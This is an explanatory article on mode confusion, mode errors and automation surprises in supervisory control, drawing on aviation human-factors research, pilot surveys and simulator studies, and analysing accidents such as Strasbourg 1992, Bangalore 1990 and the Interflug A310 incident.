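# Mode Confusion and Automation Surprises: How People Lose Track of What Automated Systems and AI Agents Are Doing

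## What do "mode", "mode confusion" and "automation surprise" mean?

A mode is a state of a system that determines how it responds to a given input or situation. For example, an autopilot may descend at a fixed number of feet per minute in one mode and along a fixed angle in another. Mode confusion is a false belief about which mode an automated system is in, or about what that mode does. A pilot who mistakes one descent mode for the other will expect the wrong descent. An automation surprise occurs when the system does something its supervisor did not expect, or fails to do something the supervisor did expect. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, examined both problems most closely in airline cockpits from the 1980s onwards. Similar questions now arise with AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that use tools to act over several steps towards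 a user's goal.

### From operating a machine to supervising it

Both problems arise mainly in supervisory control, in which a machine does the moment-to-moment work while a person sets goals, plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, works out what has gone wrong when there is a problem, and steps in if necessary. In *Supervisory Control Systems*, a chapter in a US National Research Council report, Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983) found such jobs in chemical plants and nuclear power stations, on aircraft, ships and urban railways, in computer-aided manufacturing, in the remote handling of equipment on the deep ocean floor, and in the monitoring of hospital patients.

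A pilot flying by hand feels the aircraft respond to each movement of the controls, while a pilot who has handed over the flying depends much more on instruments to judge whether the autopilot is doing the right thing. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in a 1983 paper, revisited in *The ironies of human factors* (2025), that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution. Monitoring takes skill because an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for and would be of no use when they had to take over.

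### Mode error on simple devices

Modes are much older than cockpit computers, and they cause trouble in household devices too. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, describe a universal remote control with four mode buttons, including one for the television and one for the video recorder (VCR). A viewer presses the VCR button and starts a film. Later the phone rings, and the viewer presses "mute". Nothing happens, because the remote is still in VCR mode and the mute button works only in TV mode. The remote has no display, and its buttons look the same in every mode, so the viewer has to remember which mode button was pressed last. Andre and Degani attribute the problem to the growing number of functions in ordinary products. Designers fit several functions onto the same few controls, so the effect of a control depends on the mode.

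The viewer has made a mode error, which is an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the system is in another. The cognitive psychologist Donald Norman established the term in the study of human error. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) examined roughly 1,000 incidents, about 200 of them from his own collection, in which people did something they did not intend. He called these actions slips and sorted them by their presumed source. Some arise when an unwanted learned routine starts, or when a person triggers the right routine at the wrong time. Norman placed mode errors earlier, when the person forms the intention, because the person has misclassified the situation.

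The name comes from text editors that had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. People often typed text while the editor was in command mode, or commands while it was in text mode. In one experimental editor, a user who tried to insert the word "edit" while in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and then the means of undoing the damage. Norman noted that a mode can change what a display means as well as what a button does, and gave digital watches and aircraft autopilots as examples.

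His category was wider than the one later researchers used. It included reaching up to take off glasses one is not wearing, which involves no device and no mode in the technical sense. Later work tied the term to machines and defined it so that experimenters could count the errors. In the text-editing experiments in *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* (Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton, 1992), participants made a mode error when they gave a command for moving through the text while the editor was set to insert, or typed text while it was set to take commands.

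A mode error may not really be a slip. In an ordinary slip the action departs from the intention, as when someone puts the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup. The viewer with the remote meant to press "mute" and did press it. Norman wrote that in these cases people form and carry out their intentions properly, and that the fault lies in how they have specified the situation. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, a review of research on error in complex systems, therefore find his classification of mode errors as slips problematic. They see a mode error as a mixture of a slip and a failure of assessment, because the person has lost track of the device's mode. In practice, checking one's own keystrokes does not help, because they are correct.

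According to Woods and colleagues, the 1992 crash of an airliner near Strasbourg appears to have begun partly with this classic kind of error. The pilot seems to have entered "33" to mean a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the automation was in a different descent mode, in which the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute. At a ground speed of 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent would be only about 800 feet per minute. Pilots entered both kinds of target through the same display. Nobody would confuse the two in speech, but on the panel they looked almost the same apart from a label.

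### The automation in an airliner's cockpit

The Strasbourg aircraft had a "glass cockpit", in which computer screens replace most of the separate dials. Four parts of the equipment come up often in research on mode confusion.

The flight management system is a computer that can guide the aircraft from shortly after takeoff through landing, once the crew has entered the route and the planned altitudes and speeds. The mode control panel, usually just below the windscreen, is a row of knobs and buttons with which pilots give more immediate instructions, such as to hold an altitude, turn to a heading, descend at a given rate, or follow the flight management system. The panel sets the mode in which the autopilot flies the aircraft.

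The autothrottle controls engine thrust. Pilots often have difficulty with how it works with the autopilot, because an aircraft can hold its speed in two ways. In some modes, the autothrottle adjusts thrust to hold the speed while the autopilot keeps the aircraft on a chosen path. In others, the engines stay at a fixed setting, such as idle, and the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose. The aircraft then descends as steeply as it must to keep its speed, even if the pilot intended a different path.

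Mode annunciations are displays that show the active and armed modes, usually as short labels or abbreviations. An armed mode is one the pilot has selected but that becomes active only when some condition holds. For instance, a pilot may arm the approach mode several miles from the airport, and the autopilot switches to it when the aircraft reaches the radio beams that lead down to the runway.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, count at least five ways to change altitude with this equipment, at different levels of automation. Manufacturers present this flexibility as a benefit because the pilot can choose the mode that best suits the situation. But the pilot must also know what each mode does, when to use it, how to switch smoothly between modes, and which one is active.

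### From mode error to mode awareness

Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University, who wrote that report, argued in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (*Human Factors*, 1995) that Norman's concept no longer covered the problem. The classic research had dealt with word processors and similar devices, on which people worked at their own pace. These devices did nothing until the user acted, and they changed mode only on the user's command. Early automated systems were not very different. They had few modes, the display could show the current one in a single fixed place, and an operator who mistook the mode usually found out quickly.

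On the remote control, a mode only determines what a button does, but in advanced automation such as a modern cockpit, each mode is an automatic function that can carry out a long series of actions without further instructions. The effects of a wrong setting may therefore appear long after the pilot made it.

The automation also changes mode by itself. Suppose that a pilot sets a target of 10,000 feet and selects a mode that climbs at a constant rate. Shortly before 10,000 feet, without further input from the pilot, the autopilot changes to a mode that levels the aircraft off, and then to one that holds the altitude. These are uncommanded mode changes, which the system makes without the operator directly requesting them. Woods and colleagues call such changes "indirect" and describe other ways they occur. The system may change mode to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe condition such as excessive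 speed. Or the pilot may press a button for one purpose and, because of the system's current state, also activate another mode. Most uncommanded changes are routine, and the term does not imply a malfunction. In the example, the pilot wanted the aircraft to level off.

A person supervising such a system needs what Sarter and Woods call mode awareness, the ability to track the system's current mode and anticipate its next behaviour. Knowing the current mode is enough for a user of a text editor, but a pilot also has to know which modes are armed, what conditions will activate them, and what the aircraft will do then. This takes a good mental model, or working understanding of how the system behaves.

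Mode awareness is closely related to situation awareness, a broader idea that the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and projecting what comes next. In the climb to 10,000 feet, a pilot at the first level has read the label for the active mode. At the second level, the pilot understands that the autopilot is holding a rate of climb and that something else must control the speed. At the third level, the pilot expects the mode to change near 10,000 feet and will notice if it does not. A pilot can read every label correctly and still fail at the third level.

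The change in the machines also made a new kind of failure possible. Users of the older devices erred by doing something wrong, but a supervisor can also err by doing nothing. Suppose the autopilot is in a mode that will not level off at the right height, and the crew waits for it to do so. No one has pressed a wrong button at that point, but the crew has failed to intervene. Sarter and Woods widened the concept of mode error to include these omissions. Keeping "mode error" for wrong actions and calling omissions "failures to intervene" is clearer, because the two need different safeguards. A device can ask the user to confirm a doubtful command, but this does not help when the user gives no command.

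### Belief, action and discovery

The three terms describe different things that can happen at different times. The viewer's mode confusion began with the belief that the remote would control the television. The mode error was pressing the mute button, and the surprise came a moment later, when the film stayed just as loud. With a remote control these happen too close together for the distinction to seem important, but in supervisory control the delay can be long. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, describe a gap that opens between what the crew thinks the automation will do and what it is set up to do, with the surprise coming only later. Their evidence suggests that crews generally notice the gap from what the aircraft does, such as flying past the point where it should have started down or climbing through the altitude where it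 should have levelled off, rather than from the displays. How much time they have left then depends on where the aircraft is. In the 1990 crash at Bangalore, according to Sarter and Woods, the crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact.

Any of the three can occur without the others. A pilot may be wrong about the mode for an hour and never find out, because the aircraft would have flown the same way in either mode. A pilot who knows the mode may still turn the wrong knob by accident, and a failed sensor may cause a surprise that has nothing to do with modes. The number of surprises is therefore a poor measure of how often people are confused, and it probably misses cases in which the confusion had no consequences.

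Researchers have not always kept the terms apart. Andre and Degani call "automation surprises" an ill-defined phrase and report that writers sometimes apply it to the errors that follow from a loss of mode awareness. Woods and Sarter apply it to situations in which the automation surprises the crew by what it does or doesn't do, which is closer to the sense used here. They also extend a list by the aviation researcher Earl Wiener of the questions pilots ask at such moments: what is it doing now, what will it do next, why did it do this, and how did I get into this mode? The last question arises mainly with machines that can change mode without a command.

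Researchers disagree more deeply about where the failure lies. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, identifies two approaches in the literature. One starts from the individual mind and a norm that it ought to meet. The other treats making sense of the situation as work distributed across the crew and its equipment, and studies them together. Defining mode confusion as a false belief seems to favour the first approach, but it need not put the blame on the pilot, though critics may fear that it does. The viewer's belief about the remote was false, but the remote gave no sign of its mode. For the same reason, Woods and colleagues insist that mode error is a breakdown of person and machine together, since it requires both a user who loses track and a device on which the same input has different effects. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, likewise held that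 the trouble comes from inadequate feedback and interaction rather than from too much automation.

Mode confusion is also distinct from two other failures of supervision that can look much the same from outside. Over-trust means relying on a system more than its reliability justifies, and a pilot who knows exactly which mode is active may still check on it too seldom. A supervisor can also misjudge a system's competence by being wrong about what it can do in any mode. In a simulator study by Sarter and Woods, some pilots entered a new target for the flight path but did not activate a mode that would fly to it, and were then puzzled when the aircraft did not respond. They seem to have assumed that entering the number was enough, because a human crew member would have understood what they wanted. This was partly mode confusion, since a pilot who fully understood the active mode would have known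 that the new number had no effect on it. But a clearer mode label would not by itself have corrected the belief that the automation could work out the pilot's intention.

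## How does an operator lose track of what the automation is doing?

Woods and Sarter studied this question through pilot surveys, incident reports and simulator flights. They concluded that automation surprises are most likely when three conditions occur together: the automation acts without an immediately preceding command from the user, the user's mental model of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

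These conditions reinforce one another. A person who presses a button usually looks to see whether it worked. An automatic change prompts no such check, so the person has to know when to look, and that knowledge comes from their mental model. If the model lacks the rule behind the change, the person will probably be looking elsewhere when it happens, and a few new letters on a busy display may not attract their attention.

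Confusion can occur without all three conditions, though. The universal remote control never changes mode by itself, and the Strasbourg crew seems to have entered the wrong descent by hand. Woods and Sarter inferred where the risk is greatest from a pattern across many cases, and their evidence does not show how much each condition contributes.

An operator's mental model can be flawed in several ways. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, a chapter on why skilled people make mistakes in complex work, describe "buggy" knowledge, which is wrong about how a device works, and inert knowledge, which a person has but doesn't recall when it matters. They also describe oversimplifications that work well in most situations but mislead in a few.

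A reasonable simplification of how the automation works can fail, as it did on the MD-80 airliner. According to the human factors consultant Victor Riley, in *Aviation Today*, pilots levelling off at a selected altitude sometimes adjusted the vertical speed to make the transition smoother. The adjustment switched the autopilot to vertical speed mode, which holds a rate of climb or descent and has no target altitude. The selected altitude disappeared from the panel, and a number of aircraft flew past it. This was logical to the engineers, because a constant rate of climb does not involve a target, but the pilots saw no reason why changing the rate of climb should cancel the altitude at which the aircraft was meant to stop.

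Pilots' training did not always cover such rules. Riley cites a study in which researchers from NASA, Honeywell and the University of Colorado counted 289 rules for transitions between vertical modes on another airliner, the MD-11. The training material documented fewer than half of them.

### Features of the design that hide the mode

An uncommanded mode change is especially easy to miss when the aircraft behaves much the same in the new mode. On some aircraft, if the autopilot loses the radio beam it is following to the runway, it may change to vertical speed mode and keep the current rate of descent. The designers wanted the aircraft to be in the right place when the signal returned. But the descent continues until the crew intervenes or the aircraft hits the ground. Riley gives the example of a China Northern MD-82 at Urumqi, whose autopilot disconnected during the approach and then reconnected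 in vertical speed mode, descending at 800 feet per minute. The aircraft crashed short of the runway.

An armed mode can cause the opposite problem, in which the crew expects a change that never comes. In 1983 Soviet fighters shot down a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 that had strayed into Soviet airspace. The crew had left Alaska with the autopilot holding a heading, and should then have engaged the inertial navigation system to follow their planned track across the Pacific. They may never have selected that mode. Riley points out that they may also have selected it correctly, but that it stayed armed because it would become active only within 7.5 nautical miles of the track and the aircraft never came that close. The radar data show that the aircraft never turned towards the track, which fits both explanations. If the crew did arm the mode, they had followed their usual procedure, and the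 only sign of trouble was that the aircraft did not turn.

Limited panel space leads designers to give one control several effects. The thrust lever on the Airbus A320 selects a mode when the autothrottle (which Airbus calls autothrust) is engaged, and sets the engine thrust directly when it is not. The same lever position can therefore produce different results. The effect of turning the autopilot's altitude knob also varies. Normally this only selects a new altitude, and the pilot then pulls the knob to start the climb or descent, but in some circumstances turning it is enough to change the mode.

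When two modes share a display, a pilot can dial exactly the intended digits and still give the system the wrong command. As at Strasbourg, the pilot may mean a flight path angle while the system treats the entry as a vertical speed. Sarter and Woods give the example of 2.5 degrees and 2,500 feet per minute. If the display drops the last two zeros of 2,500, it shows 25, which differs from 2.5 only by a decimal point. Rereading the number does not reveal the mistake, so the pilot has to check the separate mode indication. Sarter and Woods argue that the format of the number alone should have made the difference obvious.

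Pilots can also confuse the settings of a navigation display, which may put either north or the aircraft's direction of travel at the top. A pilot who mistakes one setting for the other misreads the aircraft's direction. Riley reports that such confusion may have contributed to the crash of a Thai Airways A310 in Nepal. The crew had broken off a landing and meant to turn 180 degrees and fly south, but they turned 360 degrees and flew north into the mountains. Investigators noted that the crew would have been changing display modes during the procedure, and that the displays lacked prominent cues to direction.

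Even when every indication is correct, the pilot may have to combine several of them to work out what the automation is doing. On the A320, the pilot selects a mode on the panel below the windscreen, and the mode annunciations appear in a row of columns at the top of the main flight display. One column shows the thrust mode, the next the vertical mode, and another whether autothrust is on. The actual engine thrust is on a different screen in the centre of the cockpit. To know what is controlling the speed, the pilot has to read the thrust and vertical modes together and know what the combination implies. Sarter and Woods therefore describe mode annunciations as raw data that the pilot must interpret. The MD-11 researchers also found that similar-looking annunciations could stand for very different flight paths.

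When a wrong setting takes effect long after the crew enters it, the error is harder to trace because the crew may have made many other entries in the meantime. The mode annunciations show only the current state, so the crew has to reconstruct the steps that led to it from memory.

Keeping track of the automation is harder still when several people can change its settings. Sarter and Woods note that many systems accept commands from one user without the others agreeing or even knowing. Two experienced pilots may also have different habits with the same equipment. Since the effect of a command can depend on earlier ones, a pilot who does not know what a colleague has entered may misjudge the result of an ordinary action.

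### When pilot and autopilot work against each other

A pilot who loses track of the mode can end up working against the autopilot. On 11 February 1991, an Airbus A310 of the East German airline Interflug was approaching Moscow with 109 people on board when the controller told the crew to break off the landing because the runway was occupied. The pilots engaged the go-around mode, in which the autopilot climbs away at high thrust. The captain thought the nose was rising too steeply and pushed the control column forward, believing this would disconnect the autopilot.

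Pushing the control column did not disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode. The crew needed to press a disconnect button, and the autopilot stayed engaged and countered the captain's push. The column moves the elevators, hinged surfaces on the tail, while the autopilot could also tilt the larger stabiliser to which they are attached. As the captain pushed the nose down, the autopilot tilted the stabiliser further nose-up, so the aircraft became more out of balance the harder the captain tried to correct the climb.

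When the aircraft reached the selected altitude, the continuing force on the column disconnected the autopilot, and the crew missed this too. With the stabiliser still set for a steep climb and the engines at high thrust, the aircraft climbed almost vertically, stalled and dived. It stalled four times in about six minutes before the pilots regained control and landed safely.

The captain's push was a mode error, because its effect depended on the autopilot's mode. It was also a sensible response to a climb that seemed too steep, and the pilots had little help in seeing why it wasn't working. They felt resistance and saw the nose rise, as they would have if the aircraft had been faulty. German investigators found no technical fault and concluded that the crew had not understood the autopilot's logic in go-around mode. Both pilots had done most of their flying on an older turboprop.

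### The crash at Bangalore

Several of these design features were involved when an Indian Airlines A320 from Bombay crashed on a golf course short of the runway at Bangalore on 14 February 1990, killing 92 of the 146 people on board. The weather was clear and the investigation found no failure in the aircraft. The pilot in the left seat was flying by hand, on the first of ten check flights he needed to become a captain. A check pilot in the right seat was supervising him and operating the autopilot panel at his request.

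On the A320, the selected mode can affect the engines even when the autopilot is off. Each pilot has a flight director, which draws bars on the main display to show how to steer the aircraft in the selected mode. If either flight director is on, the mode also determines what the autothrust does. On final approach, the autothrust should be in speed mode, adjusting the engines to hold a target speed, in this case 132 knots. In open descent mode, the engines stay at idle, so the pilot has to hold the speed by following the bars and lowering the nose. A pilot who keeps the nose up to reach the runway will lose speed.

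Sarter and Woods describe three ways to engage open descent. A pilot can select a lower altitude and pull the altitude knob, or pull the speed knob while the aircraft is in a mode called "expedite". The third way requires no pull on the knob. If the aircraft is within 200 feet of its target altitude and has begun to level off, selecting a lower altitude is enough to engage open descent. Sarter and Woods conclude that this indirect route contributed to the crash. They think the pilot did not realise the aircraft was so close to the target altitude, so he expected no change of mode and probably did not watch closely for one.

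The flight recorder supports part of this account. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *Airbus A320-231*, the aircraft began to capture a target altitude 38 seconds before impact, at about 3,500 feet above sea level. The check pilot had probably set a target of 3,300 feet earlier in the approach. Three seconds after the capture began, the flying pilot asked for a descent of 700 feet per minute, and at about the same moment the autothrust went to idle.

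The recorder did not store the settings on the autopilot panel, so nobody knows exactly what the check pilot did. Bhat (1990), the judge who led the court of inquiry, concluded in *Report on The Accident to Indian Airlines Airbus A320 Aircraft VT-EPN* that the cause of the mode change could not be identified. He thought the check pilot might have turned the altitude knob instead of the nearby vertical speed knob, selecting an altitude of 700 feet. India's Ministry of Civil Aviation called this the most probable explanation in *Indian Airlines Accident Report* (republished in 2022).

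Airbus had a different theory. The flying pilot had twice asked for a target of 6,000 feet, the go-around altitude, and nobody had set it. Airbus suggested that the check pilot now began to turn the altitude knob up towards 6,000 feet, saw the system change to a climb mode, and flicked the knob back too far. Two of the court's technical assessors, both pilots, objected that a change to climb would have sharply raised the commanded thrust. The commanded engine pressure ratio, a measure of thrust, had been 1.29 during the climb out of Bombay, but it stayed between 1.00 and 1.02 in the seconds in question.

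In both versions, the check pilot turned the altitude knob while the aircraft was capturing its target altitude, so both fit Sarter and Woods's indirect route. They differ on what he was trying to do. If he turned the wrong knob, the first error was a physical slip, which is why Bhat recommended replacing the vertical speed knob with a wheel that turns up and down. If Airbus was right, he saw one unwanted mode change and caused another while trying to undo it.

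Sarter and Woods's account of the rest of the descent fits the record less well. They write that the automation had to descend at an excessive rate to hold the speed without power. But the autopilot was off, and the aircraft did not hold its speed, which fell from 132 to 106 knots in 26 seconds. Until the last few seconds, it descended at roughly 600 to 1,000 feet per minute. The mode required the flying pilot to lower the nose, and he did not.

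Their statement that the crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact also needs correcting. The FAA's timeline gives this sequence, though the times of the spoken remarks are uncertain by about a second.

| Seconds before impact | Height above ground (feet) | Speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 600 | 136 | The aircraft begins to capture the target altitude |
| 35 | 512 | not given | The flying pilot asks for 700 feet per minute; thrust goes to idle |
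| 24 | 300 | 125 | The check pilot remarks that the aircraft is in idle open descent |
| 14 | 200 | 118 | An automatic voice calls out the height |
| 10 | 160 | not given | The check pilot asks whether the autopilot is still on |
| 7 | 125 | 106 | The flying pilot exclaims that they are going down |

The check pilot named the correct mode 24 seconds before impact, but neither pilot showed alarm until about 7 seconds before. Ten seconds before impact, the check pilot asked a question that suggests he was still confused. The crew had the mode's correct name but apparently did not understand that the engines would stay at idle while the speed fell.

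The pilots did try to change the mode. Twenty-three seconds before impact, the flying pilot switched off his flight director. This would have returned the autothrust to speed mode and increased the thrust, but only if both flight directors were off. Because the check pilot's was still on, the bars disappeared from the flying pilot's display and the engines stayed at idle. The check pilot noticed that his own was on, but it stayed on, and the inquiry was inconsistent about why. One finding, which the ministry accepted, was that one of the pilots had probably tried to switch it off and it had not responded. According to another analysis from the same inquiry, quoted by the FAA, the check pilot never pressed the button, because he would have noticed and mentioned it if the button had failed.

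The inquiry also found several weaknesses in the feedback. The A320's thrust levers stay still when the automation changes the thrust, while those on other airliners generally move, so the pilots could not see or feel from the levers that the engines were at idle. The aircraft gives no audible warning when the autothrust reduces the engines to idle during an approach, and the annunciation for open descent appears in green even when the aircraft is dangerously close to the ground. The two pilots' sidesticks are not linked, so neither could feel what the other was doing.

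The argument that weak feedback was to blame has limits. The inquiry judged the A320's low-speed display excellent. The display includes an arrow that shows the speed the aircraft will reach in ten seconds. India's Ministry of Civil Aviation argued that this arrow made it easy to hold the speed without looking at the engine readings, and noted that a conference of A320 operators had supported the fixed levers. The crew therefore had good information about their speed, but no signal strong enough to draw their attention away from the question of which mode the automation was in.

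Bhat attributed the crash to the pilots' failure to push the thrust levers forward in the 25 seconds after the engines went to idle, when they looked for the reason for the mode instead. He was right that pushing the levers in time would have saved the aircraft. But Woods and Cook warn that people who know how an event ended judge the decisions before it more harshly. In one study they describe, anaesthetists rated identical care as worse when the patient's outcome was bad. Knowing that the aircraft crashed makes the low speed look like the only thing that mattered. The pilots had not expected the mode and their attempted remedy had not worked, so it is understandable that they kept looking for the cause.

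### Why crews notice the aircraft before the display

Crews generally learn of a mode problem from the aircraft's movements, even when the mode annunciation shows the change as soon as it happens. One reason is how pilots divide their attention. Modes change rarely for much of a flight, and Sarter and Woods observe that pilots do not need to watch the annunciations continuously, but do need to predict when a change is due and look then. This works for expected changes, but an unexpected one gives pilots no reason to look. On a busy approach, several changes may also occur within a short time while the crew has other work to do.

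A pilot who looks at the mode annunciation may still not recognise the problem. The annunciation shows which mode is active, but the pilot has to work out that this mode will not do what the crew intends. That requires an understanding of the modes, and gaps in that understanding may have caused the confusion. A pilot does not need to know anything about the modes to recognise that the aircraft has passed its target altitude or sunk below its approach path, because either directly conflicts with the crew's plan.

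A crew that notices a mode error only when the aircraft behaves wrongly has less time to correct it. The crew still has to recognise the danger and act, and the aircraft has to respond. At Bangalore, the engines needed about eight seconds to go from idle to go-around thrust, and the inquiry concluded that the aircraft could have been saved until nine seconds before impact. The flying pilot spoke up two seconds after that point. He moved the thrust levers fully forward, but an automatic protection against low speed had already commanded maximum thrust, and it was too late for either to help.

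That protection may also have given the crew false reassurance. The inquiry found that pilots seemed to believe it would increase power immediately in any emergency, but it takes about a second to act after it is triggered, and the engines then need time to accelerate. The ministry rejected this finding, saying that training explained the feature clearly. The inquiry and the ministry could both be right if what the pilots had learned was inert knowledge.

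The shortage of time is worse because a situation requires more monitoring, communication and thinking as it becomes more serious or fast-moving. Woods and Sarter call this the escalation principle. Clumsy automation adds its own demands at the same moments. In half a minute, the Bangalore crew had to fly the approach, interpret an unexpected mode and coordinate two flight director switches while the automatic voice called out the falling height.

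Most breakdowns of this kind do no harm. When an aircraft fails to start its descent on time, the crew usually has plenty of height and time to correct the mistake. Woods and Sarter add that pilots and airlines learn to work around awkward features, for instance by restricting the use of some modes. Accidents therefore reveal only a small part of the problem, so researchers had to observe pilots in training and in simulators to learn how often they misunderstand their automation.

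## What did studies of airline pilots find?

In surveys from 1986 and 1987, Earl Wiener asked Boeing 757 pilots about the aircraft's automation. Among those with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20% agreed that there were modes and features of the flight management system they did not understand. These ratings did not show what the surprises were, so when Sarter and Woods put the same two statements to Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, they also asked the pilots to describe as many surprises as they could. They sent out 887 questionnaires and received 135 replies.

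Of the pilots who replied, 45% agreed that there were modes they did not understand. The figure was 54% among the 104 pilots who had never flown another glass cockpit and 11% among the 19 who had.

The largest group of problems concerned vertical navigation, in which the flight management system flies a climb or descent that the crew has programmed. In 25 reports, pilots wrote that they could not see how the system calculated its path, so they could not always anticipate or understand what it did. Nine reports described an aircraft that did not start its descent at the planned point. In one of these, a controller had told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000, and the crew had not changed the cruise altitude stored in the computer. The aircraft flew past the point where it should have started down, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before the pilots worked out why.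 When they started the descent, the aircraft descended at 6,000 feet per minute to regain its path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

Another 28 reports concerned uncommanded mode changes. Most often, the pilot had chosen a vertical speed that the aircraft could not hold without flying too fast or too slow, so the system switched modes to keep the airspeed within limits. The rate of climb or descent could then change sharply.

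Pilots also sent 54 reports about data entry problems rather than modes. Many of these arose because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, which required different formats for the same instruction.

Sarter also watched ten crews learn to fly the 737-300 during fifteen training sessions on a simulator that did not move. With few exceptions, the pilots had trouble with basic operations only in the first three sessions she observed. In later sessions, their mistakes and questions were about how the parts of the system worked together. Experienced pilots had described the same difficulties in the survey, so inexperience was not the only cause.

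Neither study could measure how often pilots were confused. Only 15% of the pilots replied to the survey, and those who had been surprised by the automation may have been more likely to reply. Pilots could also report only the surprises they had noticed. But the studies provided a list of situations in which pilots had trouble, and Sarter and Woods used it to design an experiment.

### The simulator experiment

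Twenty airline pilots each flew a one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco on a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in regular service, and the other six were about to finish their training on it. An instructor played both the second pilot and the air traffic controller, while an observer recorded what the pilot did. Sarter and Woods based the flight on problems from their earlier studies, including clearance changes that required new modes, a failed radio signal during the approach, and an altered engine setting. For events that would have taken too long to simulate, they asked the pilots what they would do, usually at a quiet point in the flight.

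Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. The pilots had much more difficulty with questions that depended on knowing how the automation would behave.

| What the pilot had to do | Pilots who succeeded, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Give the correct procedure for abandoning a take-off at 40 knots | 4 |
| Predict both of the main mode annunciations during the take-off run | 5 |
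| State the height at which the go-around mode becomes available | 5 |
| Name all three ways to leave the approach mode once the aircraft is following the radio beams | 3 |
| Explain how the system holds its speed when descending along a calculated path | 9 |
| Explain how it holds its speed in the alternative, speed-based descent | 8 |

The answer to the take-off question depended on when the autothrottle controls the thrust levers. On this aircraft, it pushes them forward to take-off power and controls them until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. After that, the pilot can move them freely. A pilot who abandons the take-off at 40 knots must therefore disconnect the autothrottle, or it will push the levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back.

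Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step. When the researchers asked whether they would also disconnect the autothrottle, three realised what they had missed. Sarter and Woods concluded that the other 13, or 65% of the group, did not understand that the autothrottle was controlling the thrust. One of the four who gave the right procedure thought it was the standard drill and did not know what it was for.

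A crew on final approach must get out of the approach mode immediately if a controller tells them to turn and stop descending at once because another aircraft is in the way. When asked how to leave the mode, 14 of the 20 pilots suggested at least one method that would not have worked. Six of them thought that pressing the approach button a second time would cancel it.

Line experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six pilots in training entered a new target without engaging a mode that would fly to it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But five of the experienced pilots tried to start the approach without first selecting a lower altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft stayed level. Sarter and Woods found major differences between the two groups on only three of the flight's tasks.

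These figures do not show how often pilots are confused in ordinary flying, because Sarter and Woods chose situations in which they expected pilots to have trouble, and the pilots were volunteers flying one type of aircraft. For the abandoned take-off, the pilots only described what they would do. Two of them said they would hold the levers back by hand in case the autothrottle moved them. Other pilots might do the same in a real take-off if they felt the levers move. Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots who did not understand the system would anticipate the need, but their experiment could not show whether they were right.

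The experiment shows that pilots can fly an aircraft competently for years with large gaps in their knowledge of its automation. Most of them relied on a few familiar modes, and situations that would have exposed the gaps were rare. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." If that was typical, pilots will overrate their own understanding in surveys.

### Knowledge that pilots did not use

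Unlike the 13 pilots who did not understand the autothrottle, the three who remembered it when asked knew the rule, but it had not come to mind when they described how they would stop the aircraft. Sarter and Woods called this inert knowledge, a term they took from research on education. They had also seen it in training, where a pilot could describe what the autothrottle did during a normal take-off but could not work out what this meant for an abandoned one.

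A person who learns a fact as an item on a list may be able to recall it when asked, but during an abandoned take-off the pilot has to recognise without a prompt that the autothrottle matters. The three pilots could answer the researchers' follow-up question because it mentioned the autothrottle. A written test would give the same prompt, so a pilot could pass it and still leave out the step when abandoning a take-off.

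The distinction also affects how researchers can measure awareness. In one method, developed by Endsley, the experimenter stops the simulator at a random moment, blanks the displays and asks the pilot what is happening. Sarter and Woods object that the questions tell the pilot what is relevant. They preferred to include events in the simulated flight that an aware pilot would visibly respond to. They acknowledge that this method is limited because it assumes that an aware pilot will act correctly and that one who acts wrongly was unaware. They interviewed pilots after the flight to check why they had or had not acted.

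### A more automated aircraft

The 737-300 was an early glass-cockpit aircraft, and later designs might have avoided its problems. Woods and Sarter (1997), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, studied the Airbus A320, whose automation had more autonomy and authority. They collected pilots' accounts of automation surprises and asked how the pilots monitored the automation and what they thought of the unusual flight controls. Sarter and Woods (2000), in a paper with the same main title, described complete flights by A320 crews in a simulator.

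Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred. The A320 also seemed to give crews more opportunities to intervene too late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods suggest that this may be because the system does more by itself and its parts are more closely linked. This fits their earlier argument that with more autonomous automation, pilots can err by failing to intervene as well as by giving wrong commands. A simulator study of one aircraft type cannot compare accident rates, so it does not show that the A320 was more dangerous than older aircraft.

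### Do pilots look at the mode annunciations?

Manufacturers treat the mode annunciations as the authoritative source of information about the automation, so researchers have used eye tracking to measure how much pilots look at them. Mumaw, Sarter and Wickens (2001) found that the annunciations typically received less than 5% of pilots' viewing time, according to the literature review in *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*. Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker (2006), in *Mode monitoring and call-outs*, tracked the eyes of two-pilot crews. The crews monitored the automation in various ways and relied little on the annunciations, especially when they were not expecting the mode to change.

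A low share of viewing time does not necessarily mean that pilots are careless, since modes rarely change for much of a flight. Polson and Javaux (2001) argued that most of these omissions were not deliberate breaches of airline policy. When a pilot engages a mode, other displays change, the thrust levers may move and the aircraft begins the manoeuvre. Pilots learn to use these patterns to confirm that the mode has engaged. This habit gives them little protection against mode changes they did not command.

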